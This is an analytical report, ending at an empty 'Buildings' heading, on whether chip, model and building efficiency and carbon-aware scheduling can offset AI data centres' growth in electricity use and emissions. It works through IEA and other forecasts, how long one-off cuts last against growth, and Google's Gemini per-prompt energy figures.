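# Can efficiency and carbon-aware scheduling offset the growth of AI data centres?

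## What has to be offset, and how to do the sum

A data centre is a building full of servers, with the power supply and cooling they need. Artificial intelligence (AI) is driving a rapid expansion of data centres because AI models run on accelerators, chips such as GPUs and TPUs that do many calculations in parallel and draw a lot of power. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030, a rise of a little over 14% a year. Terawatt-hours measure energy, while gigawatts (GW) measure power, the rate at which energy is used. A load of 1 GW running all year uses 8.76 TWh, so 485 TWh corresponds to a steady draw of about 55 GW.

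Engineers can work against this growth by making chips, AI models and buildings more efficient. They can also use carbon-aware scheduling, which means choosing when and where computing work runs so that it uses lower-carbon electricity. Work can run earlier or later, when the local grid is cleaner (temporal shifting), or move to an existing data centre on a cleaner grid (spatial shifting). Companies can also choose places with cleaner grids for new data centres (siting). To offset growth, these measures would have to cut electricity use or emissions by as much as growth adds. Working out whether they can takes measurements and some arithmetic that is easy to get wrong.

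### Emissions as a product

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, estimated the emissions from training an AI model by multiplication. Hours of training, times the number of processors, times the average power of each, gives the energy the servers use. A factor for the building's overheads and another for the cleanliness of the electricity turn that into emissions. They left out the manufacture of the hardware. With that added, and with hours and processors replaced by a general amount of work, the sum covers any data centre:

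**emissions = computing work × energy per unit of work × PUE × carbon intensity + embodied emissions**

The first three factors alone give electricity use.

Growth enters the sum through computing work, the amount of calculation people ask for. The energy used per unit of work depends on the chip, the model and the load, which is the share of a data centre's computing capacity in use. Load matters because idle servers still draw power. Vanderbauwhede (2025), in *Modelling Scenarios for Carbon-aware Geographic Load Shifting of Compute Workloads*, assumes that an idle AI server draws 30% of its active power. At 50% load, the server would draw an average of 65% of its active power while doing half the work, so each unit of work would use 30% more energy than at full load.

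Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by what its computing equipment uses. The minimum is 1.0, which would mean no electricity went to cooling or was lost in power delivery. The industry average is 1.52, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), while Google reports 1.09 across its fleet for 2025. Lowering PUE from 1.09 to 1.0 would cut a company's data-centre electricity use by only about 8%.

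Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, in grams of CO2 equivalent. The yearly national averages in Vanderbauwhede's paper include 44 g for France, 211 g for the United Kingdom and 369 g for the United States. These are average intensities, which cover all the power on a grid. Marginal intensity covers only the extra generation needed to meet extra load. A grid that gets half its power from wind, at 11 g, and half from gas, at 490 g, has an average intensity of about 250 g. If a data centre adds load while the turbines are already producing all they can, gas plants supply the difference, and the marginal intensity is 490 g. If some turbines have been switched off because the grid cannot use their output (curtailment), the operator may turn them back on to supply the extra load, and the marginal intensity is then 11 g. According to *Ichnos+* (2026),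 a method for estimating the footprint of scientific computing, marginal intensity is in theory the better measure of what shifting achieves, but average intensity is easier to obtain and is what emissions accounts use.

Embodied emissions come from making servers and buildings rather than running them. They are usually spread over the life of the equipment. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* gives a worked example of a device with 1,000 kg of embodied emissions and a four-year life, which comes to about 28 g for every hour of use.

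The share of total emissions that is embodied is uncertain. The data-centre simulations in *OpenDC-STEAM* (2026) use an assumed share of 40%, whereas the share in Vanderbauwhede's solar scenario for four AI data centres is about 18%. The share depends partly on the grid, as Vanderbauwhede's figures for a single AI server show. The server draws 4.55 kilowatts when active, runs at a load of 83% in a building with a PUE of 1.16, and uses about 40,700 kWh a year. Its embodied emissions are about 2.1 tonnes a year. On the average American grid, its operating emissions are 15 tonnes a year, and the embodied part is 12% of the total. On the cleaner French grid, the same server causes only 1.8 tonnes of operating emissions, so more than half the total is embodied and further scheduling has less left to save.

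The table shows which term each measure acts on.

| Term | Measures that lower it | Do they cut the data centres' electricity use? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing work | None of those considered here | – |
| Energy per unit of work | Better chips, leaner models, higher load | Yes |
| PUE | Better cooling and power supply | Yes |
| Carbon intensity | Temporal shifting, spatial shifting, siting | No |
| Embodied emissions | Longer server lives, fewer spare servers | No |

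Demand flexibility is a data centre's ability to lower its power draw temporarily when the grid is short of power. It mainly changes which power plants the grid has to build and run, so it affects carbon intensity indirectly and does not fit neatly into any row.

Because the factors multiply, gains in several of them compound. Patterson and colleagues compared the energy and emissions of training the Transformer, a language model from 2017, on the hardware and average grid of that year with those of reaching the same quality in 2021 using a better model, Google's own chips, an efficient building and a cleaner location. Energy fell 83-fold and emissions 747-fold, and cleaner electricity accounts for the ninefold difference. These reductions are for a fixed task. Patterson and colleagues also predicted that the total footprint of training would shrink during the 2020s if the whole field adopted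 such practices, but that also requires computing work to grow more slowly than the other factors fall.

### Flat electricity, flat emissions, or less than projected

People who say that efficiency or scheduling "offsets" AI's growth may have any of three goals in mind. The first is to hold electricity use flat. Scheduling and siting cannot do this, because they change only when and where electricity is used. The second is to hold emissions flat while electricity use grows, which cleaner power can help with. The third and weakest is to keep electricity use or emissions below a projection. Any saving achieves that, even if both keep rising.

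Google's electricity use rose 37% in 2025, as ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* reported, while emissions from its own operations and purchased electricity fell 2%. Supply-chain emissions, which include hardware manufacturing and make up around 80% of its footprint, rose 25%, and its total emissions rose. Google therefore missed the goal of flat electricity use and met the goal of flat emissions only for its operations and purchased electricity. Yet Google's *2026 Environmental Report* lists more than 58 million tonnes of emissions "avoided" in 2025, and Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* cites the company's estimate that its footprint would otherwise have been five times larger.

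The avoided tonnes are relative to a scenario in which Google took no action. If that scenario assumes the same amount of computing on much less efficient machines, it describes a fleet that Google would probably never have paid for, because the power bill would have been several times higher. Efficiency is part of the reason the computing exists. The Green Software Foundation asks anyone reporting an improvement to calculate the baseline with the same method and assumptions, leaving out only the action in question. That makes comparisons consistent, but it does not show how much computing people would have done without the improvement.

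Claims of flat emissions also need checking for how the company counts its electricity. *The environmental impact, carbon emissions and sustainability of computing* (2025), a study of the ATLAS particle-physics experiment, defines a location-based figure as one that uses the mean carbon intensity of the local grid, and a market-based figure as one that uses the intensity of the power a company has contracted to buy. Google's operational emissions fell 2% while its electricity use rose 37%, so the carbon intensity in its accounts must have dropped by roughly 28% in one year. Whole grids do not change that fast. *Sustainable Processor Design* (Eeckhout, 2026) gives a decline of 2.5% a year for Europe. Most of the drop must therefore reflect contracts for clean power, which may well lead to new wind and solar farms but do not change what the grid was burning when the servers ran.

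This sum excludes emissions that AI may help other industries avoid, such as the 41 million tonnes Google credits to products like fuel-efficient routing.

### How long a cut lasts

Suppose that emissions grow by a share *g* each year, so that after *t* years they have multiplied by (1 + *g*)^*t*. Some measure then cuts them once, by a share *r*. They are back where they started when

(1 − *r*) × (1 + *g*)^*t* = 1

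Taking logarithms gives the time the cut has bought:

***t* = −ln(1 − *r*) / ln(1 + *g*)**

The same formula works for electricity, and the table applies it to three growth rates. The lowest, 15%, is close to the IEA's projection for all data centres. The middle one, 22%, is the consultancy McKinsey's mid-range projection for data-centre capacity, which Vanderbauwhede uses. The highest, 50%, is the IEA's figure for growth in electricity use in 2025 at AI-focused data centres, meaning those with many servers that carry accelerators.

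| One-off cut | 15% growth a year | 22% growth a year | 50% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4 months | 3.1 months | 1.5 months |
| 10% | 9.0 months | 6.4 months | 3.1 months |
| 20% | 1.6 years | 1.1 years | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 5.0 years | 3.5 years | 1.7 years |

The 5% row matters most for scheduling, because Vanderbauwhede expects spatial shifting to save about that much. Emissions stay 5% below the path they would have followed for as long as the measure is in place, and the tonnes saved increase as the total grows. But at 15% growth, emissions pass their old level after 4.4 months and keep rising. The measure can fairly be called a lasting success if the goal is to beat a projection, or a delay if the goal is to keep emissions flat.

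The result also depends on which growth rate goes into the formula. Vanderbauwhede compares a cut in emissions with growth in capacity, which in effect assumes that the grid gets no cleaner. The IEA expects data-centre emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035. If that doubling takes ten years, emissions grow by about 7% a year, and a 5% cut offsets nearly nine months of growth. That is still a short time, though twice as long as at 15% growth.

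To keep a total flat for good, the cut has to come round again every year. If 100 units grow by 15% to 115, getting back to 100 means removing 15 out of 115, or 13%. In general the yearly cut is

***r* = *g* / (1 + *g*)**

which gives 18% for growth of 22% and 33% for growth of 50%. Five years of 13% cuts add up to a halving, as one would expect when the thing being held flat would otherwise have doubled. Eeckhout (2025), in *The Sustainability Gap for Computing*, does this sum for all computing devices, from watches to servers. Their number grows by 9.4% a year, so the footprint of each device must shrink by 8.6% every year just to keep the total level. Bringing the total down by 7.6% a year, the pace the United Nations gave in 2019 for meeting the Paris climate agreement, takes a yearly cut of 15.5% per device. With growth of 15%, the same target would require about 20%.

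Few measures can keep producing new savings. Successive generations of chips can, at least for a time, but improvements to buildings reach a limit. A fleet already at a PUE of 1.09 could cut its energy use by at most another 8% this way, which would offset about seven months of growth at 15% a year. Shifting also stops adding savings once all the work that can move is running in the cleanest hours and places available.

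Both formulas treat *r* and *g* as independent, but with efficiency they may not be, because people tend to use a service more when it becomes cheaper to run. Economists call this the rebound effect. If the extra use exceeds the saving, it is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist who noticed in 1865 that better steam engines had raised Britain's coal consumption. A cut of *r* in energy per unit of work is cancelled once work rises by *r* / (1 − *r*), so 25% more work cancels a 20% saving, and twice as much work cancels a 50% saving. Eeckhout therefore tests chip designs under two assumptions, one that a device does a fixed amount of work and the other that it runs for a fixed time and does more. He classes specialised accelerators among the designs that lower emissions only in the fixed-work case.

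Subtracting efficiency gains from a projection of electricity use can also count the same improvement twice. If a fleet's computing work grows by 60% in a year while its energy per unit of work falls by 28%, its electricity use grows by 15%. That 15% already includes the 28% improvement, so the 28% can't be subtracted again. The yearly 13% saving needed to keep electricity use flat must be additional to the progress already in the forecast.

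## How much electricity data centres are projected to use

How long a cut in electricity use or emissions can offset growth depends on the growth rate, which forecasters have to project. Many companies do not publish how much electricity their data centres use, so forecasters must estimate even current consumption from indirect evidence, and their results depend heavily on which evidence they choose.

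### What forecasters count

For the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, published in April 2026, analysts counted servers. They took figures for yearly shipments, past and projected, from market-research firms such as IDC and Omdia, and worked out from the lifetime of a server how many are in service. To allow for idle power, the IEA calculates each server's draw as follows:

**average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power**

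The analysts then added storage drives and network equipment and multiplied the total by a PUE suited to the climate and the type of building. In 2025 the computing equipment used 352 TWh, and an average PUE of 1.38 brings that to the 485 TWh given for all data centres.

This method ties the forecast to the number of machines that factories can make, but it is weak on what happens after delivery. The IEA applies American estimates of server lifetimes and utilisation rates to the whole world, and a server waiting in a warehouse for a power connection uses no electricity. The industry's shipment projections reach only about five years ahead, so the figures for 2035 are based on much less evidence than those for 2030.

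Other forecasters add up the projects that developers have announced or the grid connections they have requested. This can overestimate demand, because developers can file requests for projects they may never build. In Texas, the grid operator, ERCOT, had requests from large users, about three-quarters of them data centres, for 63 GW in December 2024, 130 GW four months later and over 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record demand is 85 GW. Requests fall when applying costs money. According to *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), by the energy research firm BloombergNEF, Ohio Power's new terms for large customers cut its queue from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. For distant years, this method can instead underestimate demand, because developers have not yet announced most of the buildings that will open in 2035.

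A third method is to forecast capacity, the most power that data centres could draw. Actual use is far lower because operators leave room for growth and breakdowns. The IEA puts installed capacity at 114 GW in 2025. At full power all year, data centres would use about 1,000 TWh, twice the real figure, so the IEA's average load is 48% of capacity. Converting gigawatts of capacity into terawatt-hours requires assuming an average load, and a small change in that assumption changes the result a lot.

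Companies publish too little about how people use AI to project its electricity use directly from that. For text queries alone, the IEA calculated that ten billion a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use roughly 3.6 TWh a year at a generous 1 watt-hour each. That is less than 1% of what data centres use now. Companies must therefore want most of their new capacity for other work, such as training models, generating video and running agents (AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps). No company that has published per-query figures has said how it will divide its capacity among these uses.

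### The IEA's projections

Data centres' total electricity use rose 17% in 2025, while use at AI-focused sites rose 50%. The IEA projects future use in four cases. In the central one, the Base Case, data centres use 945 TWh in 2030, which the agency usually rounds to 950.

| Case | What the IEA assumes | TWh in 2030 | Growth a year, 2025–2030 | TWh in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI; supply shortages ease over time | 1,008 | 15.8% | 1,637 |
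| Base | Present trends in AI, investment and supply | 945 | 14.3% | 1,193 |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for services as the Base Case, with leaner models and other savings | 868 | 12.3% | 1,013 |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, less investment, local obstacles | 833 | 11.4% | 942 |

The IEA's cases are close together in 2030. The highest and lowest differ by 175 TWh, which is about half the 348 TWh that even the Headwinds case adds to the 2025 total. The cases spread out after 2030, and the IEA calls its 2035 figures exploratory.

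The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to more than triple, to about 465 TWh in 2030. This implies that they used roughly 150 TWh in 2025 and account for about two-thirds of the sector's growth. Use by all other data centres together grows by less than 8% a year. AI-focused sites' use rises faster than shipments of accelerators, which grow 2.2-fold over the same period, because servers stay in use for several years and each year's deliveries add to those already running. The forecast already includes a marked slowdown, since tripling in five years is about 25% a year, half the pace of 2025. If AI-focused sites kept growing at 50% a year, they alone would use more than 1,000 TWh in 2030.

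The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that data centres will use roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026). This projection is for the Stated Policies Scenario, which follows the policies governments have adopted or announced, and implies growth of 15.6% a year from 2025. It is close to the agency's April projection for Lift-Off, its most aggressive case, though the November figure is rounded, so the comparison is imprecise. Across the two reports, the IEA's central projection is growth of 14–16% a year.

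For comparison, Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030 report finds* (2026) projects that the world's total electricity demand will grow by 3.6% a year. Data centres are projected to account for about 3% of that demand in 2030 and a little under a tenth of the growth up to then. In the United States, however, they accounted for around half of the growth in demand in 2025, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*.

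### Why other forecasts are higher

BloombergNEF expects data centres to use 2,354 TWh in 2035, about 7% of the world's electricity. That is twice the IEA's Base Case for the same year and 44% above its Lift-Off Case. The IEA's better-known figure of 950 TWh is for 2030, so comparing it with BloombergNEF's overstates the disagreement.

Part of the gap comes from different starting points. BloombergNEF describes its figure as a near quadrupling, so it must start from about 600 TWh, and either counts more than the IEA does or starts from a later year. The rest of the gap comes from growth after 2030. Quadrupling in ten years takes growth of about 15% a year, which is the rate the IEA projects up to 2030. BloombergNEF in effect continues that rate for another five years, while growth in the IEA's Base Case falls to under 5% a year.

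BloombergNEF's American figures follow the same pattern. Walton (2026) reports in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* that the firm's base model gives about 118 GW for 2030, not far above the 100 GW of American capacity in the IEA's Base Case, while its chip-based model gives as much as 207 GW by 2033. TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) covers a separate BloombergNEF forecast of 194 GW for 2035, 83% more than the firm had forecast seven months earlier, in December. In *AI数据中心电力需求激增，美国2035年或消耗全国20%用电量*, a Chinese news article on that forecast, 卜 attributes the increase mainly to developers announcing many more projects. The forecast therefore has the same weakness as project pipelines.

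These gigawatt figures must be closer to peak demand or capacity than to average power draw. A steady 194 GW would use 1,700 TWh a year, which would be 20% of American electricity only if the country used 8,500 TWh, about twice what it uses now. Calculations should therefore not treat the figures as power drawn all year.

The consultancy McKinsey, whose mid-range rate of 22% was used in the calculations above, projects that capacity will grow by 19–27% a year. This is higher than the IEA's projection mainly because McKinsey expects more building. Comparing capacity with electricity use explains little of the gap, since capacity in the IEA's Base Case grows by 14.7% a year, almost as fast as electricity use, because the share of capacity in use hardly changes. Over five years, McKinsey's lower rate multiplies capacity by 2.4 and its upper rate by 3.3, compared with 2.0 for the IEA. At the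 upper rate, a 5% cut would offset only 2.6 months of growth.

The IEA's figures for 2030 have the firmest support because they are based on machines that manufacturers expect to deliver. Nobody has that kind of evidence for 2035. BloombergNEF's forecast is best read as what happens if growth continues at its present pace.

### The efficiency already in the forecast

The risk of counting efficiency gains twice is real with these projections, because the IEA states that they already include substantial improvements.

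In the IEA's Base Case, data centres use 945 TWh in 2030, including 732 TWh for computing equipment, and their average PUE falls from 1.38 to 1.29. If the PUE stayed at 1.38, the total would be 1,010 TWh. The forecast therefore already includes a saving of 65 TWh from better cooling and power supply, about as much as all of Europe's data centres used in 2024. Further savings from cooling and power supply would require an average PUE below 1.29.

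The mistake is larger with chips. The IEA reports that the leading AI chips have improved their performance per watt by 30–40% a year over the past decade. At the lower rate, five years of gains would divide the energy per calculation by 3.7. Applying that reduction to the 465 TWh that AI-focused sites are projected to use in 2030 gives a mistaken estimate of about 125 TWh, less than those sites used in 2025.

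A forecast based on shipments multiplies the number of servers by the power each one draws. A new chip that does 30% more work for the same power does not change the result, because the customer gets more computing from the same amount of electricity. If the whole fleet improved at 30% a year, AI-focused sites would do about 11 times as much computing in 2030 on three times the electricity. In practice the fleet lags behind the newest chips, so the multiple would be smaller. Better chips can lower the forecast only if they lead customers to buy fewer servers, or servers that draw less power, than the market researchers expect.

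### Emissions and the power mix

Data centres' electricity use will rise by 106% by 2030 and their emissions by 70%, according to Kitson (2026) in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, an article on the November *World Energy Outlook*. If the power supply stayed as it is, emissions would also rise by 106%, so cleaner power would prevent about a third of that increase.

Electricity use grows by 15.6% a year and emissions by 11.2%, so emissions per kilowatt-hour fall by about 3.8% a year. They would have to fall by 13.5% a year to hold total emissions flat. With total emissions growing by 11.2% a year, a 5% cut offsets just under six months of growth. The previous section's estimate of nearly nine months was higher because it spread the IEA's doubling evenly over the decade to 2035, but most of the rise comes before 2030.

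Cleaner power has so little effect because of where the data centres are. The table shows the IEA's April electricity figures alongside the shares Kitson reports.

| Region | TWh in 2025 | TWh in 2030 | Share of world growth | Main source of power in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 224 | 426 | 44% | Gas, around 60% |
| China | 117 | 277 | 35% | Coal, nearly half (AI data centres) |
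| Europe | 72 | 114 | 9% | Renewables, around 70% (EU only) |

Nearly four-fifths of the projected growth is in the United States and China, where fossil fuels are the largest source of electricity. The European Union has by far the cleanest mix, but all of Europe adds only 42 TWh. At the 490 g per kilowatt-hour used earlier for gas, a 60% gas share produces 294 g for every kilowatt-hour an American data centre uses, even if its other sources are carbon-free. The current US average for all electricity is 369 g, which leaves limited room for improvement.

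In its April figures, the IEA projects that data centres worldwide will use about 360 TWh of renewable power, 340 TWh from gas and nearly 120 TWh from nuclear in 2030, with coal supplying about a fifth of their electricity. Renewables and nuclear together would supply a little under half, slightly less than the 50% share of all the world's electricity that the IEA projects for them that year in *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. According to the IEA, technology companies' long-term contracts with renewable plants equal almost half of data centres' current consumption, but the local grid may still be burning gas or coal when the servers run.

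The IEA expects data centres to remain a small part of the power sector's emissions, at about 2% in 2035. But the sector's total emissions are no longer rising much. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts an increase of 1% in 2026 and none in 2027, so data centres are adding emissions while the rest of the sector is roughly steady.

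Estimates of present emissions are also uncertain. A peer-reviewed, Harvard-led study published in November 2026 covered 403 of the largest American data centres. From May 2024 to April 2025 they used 82 TWh of electricity, 54% of it from fossil fuels, and caused 25.7 million tonnes of CO2, according to EconoTimes' *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (2026). That is more than Denmark emits (WGAU, *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*, 2026). About half came from Virginia, Iowa and Ohio, according to Focal News' *Harvard-led study finds largest U.S. data centers emit as much carbon* (2026), and the researchers had to find sites from satellite images because companies keep their locations secret.

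*Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, an earlier draft by the same team (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), estimated emissions of 52 million tonnes, twice the published total, for the same number of sites over the same twelve months. The draft's figures imply electricity use of about 93 TWh, which explains little of the difference. Nearly all of it comes from the carbon intensity, which is about 560 g per kilowatt-hour in the draft, 52% above the American average. The published totals imply 313 g, which is 15% below the average.

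The published figure is more plausible. It works out to about 580 g per fossil kilowatt-hour, which fits a mixture of gas and some coal. The draft's figure works out to around 930 g, which would require nearly all the fossil power to come from coal. Even so, the two versions of the study differ by a factor of two, which is larger than most of the savings that scheduling could offer. The 25.7 million tonnes also cover only some American data centres, since the 403 sites used about two-fifths of the electricity that the IEA attributes to data centres in the country.

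### Shortages that may slow growth

Data centres may also use less electricity than forecast because companies cannot build or power them fast enough. The IEA regards these constraints as the main reason its more aggressive cases have become less likely in the next few years.

Memory chips are the tightest constraint on the computing side. AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which takes three times as much factory capacity to make as the same amount of ordinary memory. The leading systems each held less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will hold more than 1,000 by 2027. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new factory takes about two years to bring into operation, so the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until late 2027. Analysts estimate that until then memory makers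 can supply enough for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year. The Base Case requires roughly that much, which leaves hardly any room for faster growth. The war in the Middle East adds another risk, because Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium and chip factories have no substitute for it.

Power is the other constraint. A developer can build a data centre in one to two years, but in many places a grid connection takes five to ten. Transformers take two to three years to arrive and gas turbines about five. Manufacturers can make 50–60 GW of turbines a year, and orders jumped by 70% in 2025. Data centres were only one cause, since American buyers ordered roughly 54 GW and only about a tenth of that was to power data centres directly. Operators who build gas plants on their own sites therefore join the same queue as the utilities. Even with onsite gas included, BloombergNEF expects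 American supply to fall about 19 GW short of data centres' demand in 2035.

Financing and local opposition can also hold up projects. The IEA's projection requires $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030, more than AI companies can pay from their own funds. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion.

Shortages mostly postpone growth. The IEA expects them to ease after 2030, when its cases differ most. Until then, a company with more work than its grid connection can power will probably use more efficient chips to run more of that work, without reducing its electricity use. If electricity use in 2028 is lower than forecast, the reason may well be a shortage of memory or transformers, so the difference should not be attributed to efficiency without checking how much computing operators wanted to do.

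## Measured gains in energy per chip, per task and per building

The forecasts already include some efficiency gains, so any further offset depends on how fast efficiency can improve and where it stops. Published rates of improvement range from about 1% a year for the average building's overheads, as implied by the IEA's forecast, to a 33-fold gain in one year for answering a question. They differ this much because some are for chips, some for finished answers and some for buildings, and a gain in one seldom carries over in full to the others.

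### Chips

Engineers usually rate an AI chip by its performance per watt, which is its maximum calculations per second divided by its rated power. The IEA puts the yearly improvement for the leading chips at 30–40%, which means each calculation takes 23–29% less energy than it did a year earlier. Progress is uneven, and it is gradually slowing because manufacturers are running out of easy ways to shrink transistors.

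Some of the past gain came from less exact arithmetic. Chips can store a number in 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer, and shorter numbers take less energy to move and multiply. The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, an August 2026 article by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, reports that calculations per joule have risen about 150-fold since 2016, and describes this as a doubling every two years. But doubling every two years would give only a 32-fold rise in a decade. The remaining factor of about five probably comes from the shorter numbers that newer chips can handle. These savings will run out, because a model's answers get worse when its numbers become too short.

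Speed tests can also make a new chip look more efficient than it is. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft staff, compares Nvidia's H100 chip with the next generation. In a standard test, the newer B200 generated text 2.8 to 3.4 times as fast as the H100, but chips of its generation do only 47–82% more calculations per watt at the same precision.

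Chips use less than half of an AI data centre's power, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for the research group Epoch AI. Moving data between chips and memory takes a growing share, according to the IEA. Manufacturers are trying to reduce the energy this takes by stacking memory on top of processors and replacing electrical links with optical ones. Optical links between racks are entering production, and optical links between chips should follow in 2027–2028, but their effect on the energy use of a whole fleet is still uncertain.

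Some improvements save no electricity. Oviedo's team cites evidence that managing chips' power more tightly can lower a cluster's peak power draw by 20%, or let the operator fit up to 30% more servers into the same cluster. An operator short of grid capacity will probably add the servers.

### Models and software

Training builds a model, and inference uses the finished model to answer requests. The IEA believes inference now uses more energy than training. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes the whole prompt in one pass, then writes its answer one token at a time. Writing usually takes most of the energy, because each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip cannot produce them all at once.

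Batching, or handling many users' requests together, keeps the chip busy. The public benchmark AI Energy Score runs one request at a time and gives about 1.0 Wh per query for Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, after Oviedo and colleagues adjust the figure to 8-bit numbers. Two tests under conditions closer to a commercial service give 0.04 and 0.05 Wh for the same model. Batching and the software that manages it therefore account for a difference of 20-fold or more. However, larger batches make each user wait longer.

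Caching stores the intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so it doesn't repeat that work for every new token. Lower-precision arithmetic uses the shorter numbers described above. Going from 16 to 8 bits multiplies an H100's output by 1.4 to 2.4, and still shorter formats on newer chips could give a further gain of 1.5 to 3 times if the answers stay as good. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, which makes text generation two to three times as fast.

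The largest gains come from using a smaller model. Distillation, in which engineers train a small model to imitate a large one, has cut energy use five- to tenfold. A mixture-of-experts model activates only a small part of its network for each token. Routing software can send easy requests to small models, which in some tests cut costs two- to fourfold while keeping 97% of the quality.

Large services already use many of these methods, so only some of the possible savings are still to come. Oviedo and colleagues simulated queries to models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), with batching and caching already in place, and found a median of 0.31 Wh. Separately, better hardware and buildings would lower this to 0.16 Wh, better serving software to 0.11 Wh and better models to 0.08 Wh. With moderate gains from all three, energy per query would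 fall 8- to 20-fold. The estimate combines results that other researchers reported for single techniques. It holds only if the gains multiply when the techniques are used together and smaller models answer as well as large ones.

The IEA cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. That is a cut of about 65% a year, more than twice as fast as chips improve. The estimate covers the computing used to train models, so it does not translate directly into energy per answer. The IEA wrote in April 2026 that energy use per AI task had fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years.

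Newer evidence from the Sustainable AI Group appears to contradict this. In September 2026 the group launched CLEER, a method for estimating the energy use of commercial models whose developers publish no measurements. Its researchers based the estimates on measurements of more than 20 open models in over 2,400 test runs. They found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use, but energy use for the same task varied between models by a factor of more than 30.

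Both findings can be right, because the halving applies to a fixed level of performance, while CLEER compares whichever models companies released. According to Ostrovsky, developers have made models much larger and more capable, which has outweighed the savings. Customers could now get the performance of two years ago for far less energy, but they may save nothing if they always move to the newest top model.

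### A whole service: the Gemini measurement

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known measurement of a commercial service. Google staff measured the power that servers drew while running Gemini, the company's AI assistant, and divided the energy by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh.

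| Part of the system | Wh per median prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 | 58% |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines held ready for busy periods and breakdowns | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and other building overheads | 0.02 | 8% |

This boundary is wider than that of most benchmarks. If the team had counted only accelerators in the most efficient tenth of data centres, the result would have been 0.10 Wh. The measurement excludes training, data storage, networks outside the data centre and users' own devices. Halving the accelerators' energy and changing nothing else would lower the total by only 29%.

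Elsworth and colleagues calculated their "median" in an unusual way. They worked out the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and reported the average for the model that served the prompt at the halfway point. They chose a median because a few very heavy prompts would distort an overall average. But those prompts still use electricity, and an operator's power bill depends on the average.

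In Oviedo's simulation, the median query uses 0.31 Wh, but a billion queries use 0.73 GWh, an average of 0.73 Wh each. A 31% allowance for networks, spare machines and uneven demand explains part of the difference. The rest arises because, before that allowance, the average query uses about 1.8 times as much energy as the median one.

The energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to improvements in the models and 1.4 to better use of machines. The 33-fold fall implies a median of about 7.9 Wh in May 2024. That is more than twice the 3 Wh that the researcher Alex de Vries estimated for a ChatGPT query in 2023, a figure that Oviedo's team considers outdated and too high. Some of the fall therefore reflects an inefficient starting point, and Google cannot repeat that part of the gain.

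The method can also exaggerate the effect of a change in the mix of models. Suppose a small model uses 0.1 Wh per prompt and a large one uses 5 Wh. If the small model's share of prompts rises from 45% to 55%, the median falls 50-fold, from 5 Wh to 0.1 Wh, while the average falls by only 18%. Google serves distilled models such as Gemini Flash, but it has not published the mix for the two dates, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 33-fold fall came from a change in the mix.

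The Decoder, a technology news site, argued that Google's focus on a single light query distracts from the billions sent every day. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, pointed out that Google's study does not define a "prompt" precisely. Shaolei Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao, two researchers whose earlier estimates the study cites, objected that Google compared its median with other people's averages and did not say how long the median prompt was. They also wanted location-based emissions figures.

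Google reports 0.03 g of CO2 equivalent per median prompt, using its market-based intensity of 94 g per kilowatt-hour. The location-based intensity for the same year was 345 g, which gives about 0.09 g per prompt once embodied emissions are added, nearly three times as much. The reported 44-fold fall in emissions also includes a 1.4-fold drop in market-based intensity, from 135 g to 94 g, while location-based intensity fell by only 6%.

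Google has not updated the measurement since. Its *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* (2026) still compares May 2024 with May 2025, and a footnote adds that the figure may change as models and users' habits do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh in June 2025 without saying what the figure covered. Ostrovsky's July 2026 estimate is about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, but it includes a share of the energy for developing the model, so it does not show that chatbots have become less efficient. None of these figures measures total energy use, which reached a record at Google in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

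### Buildings

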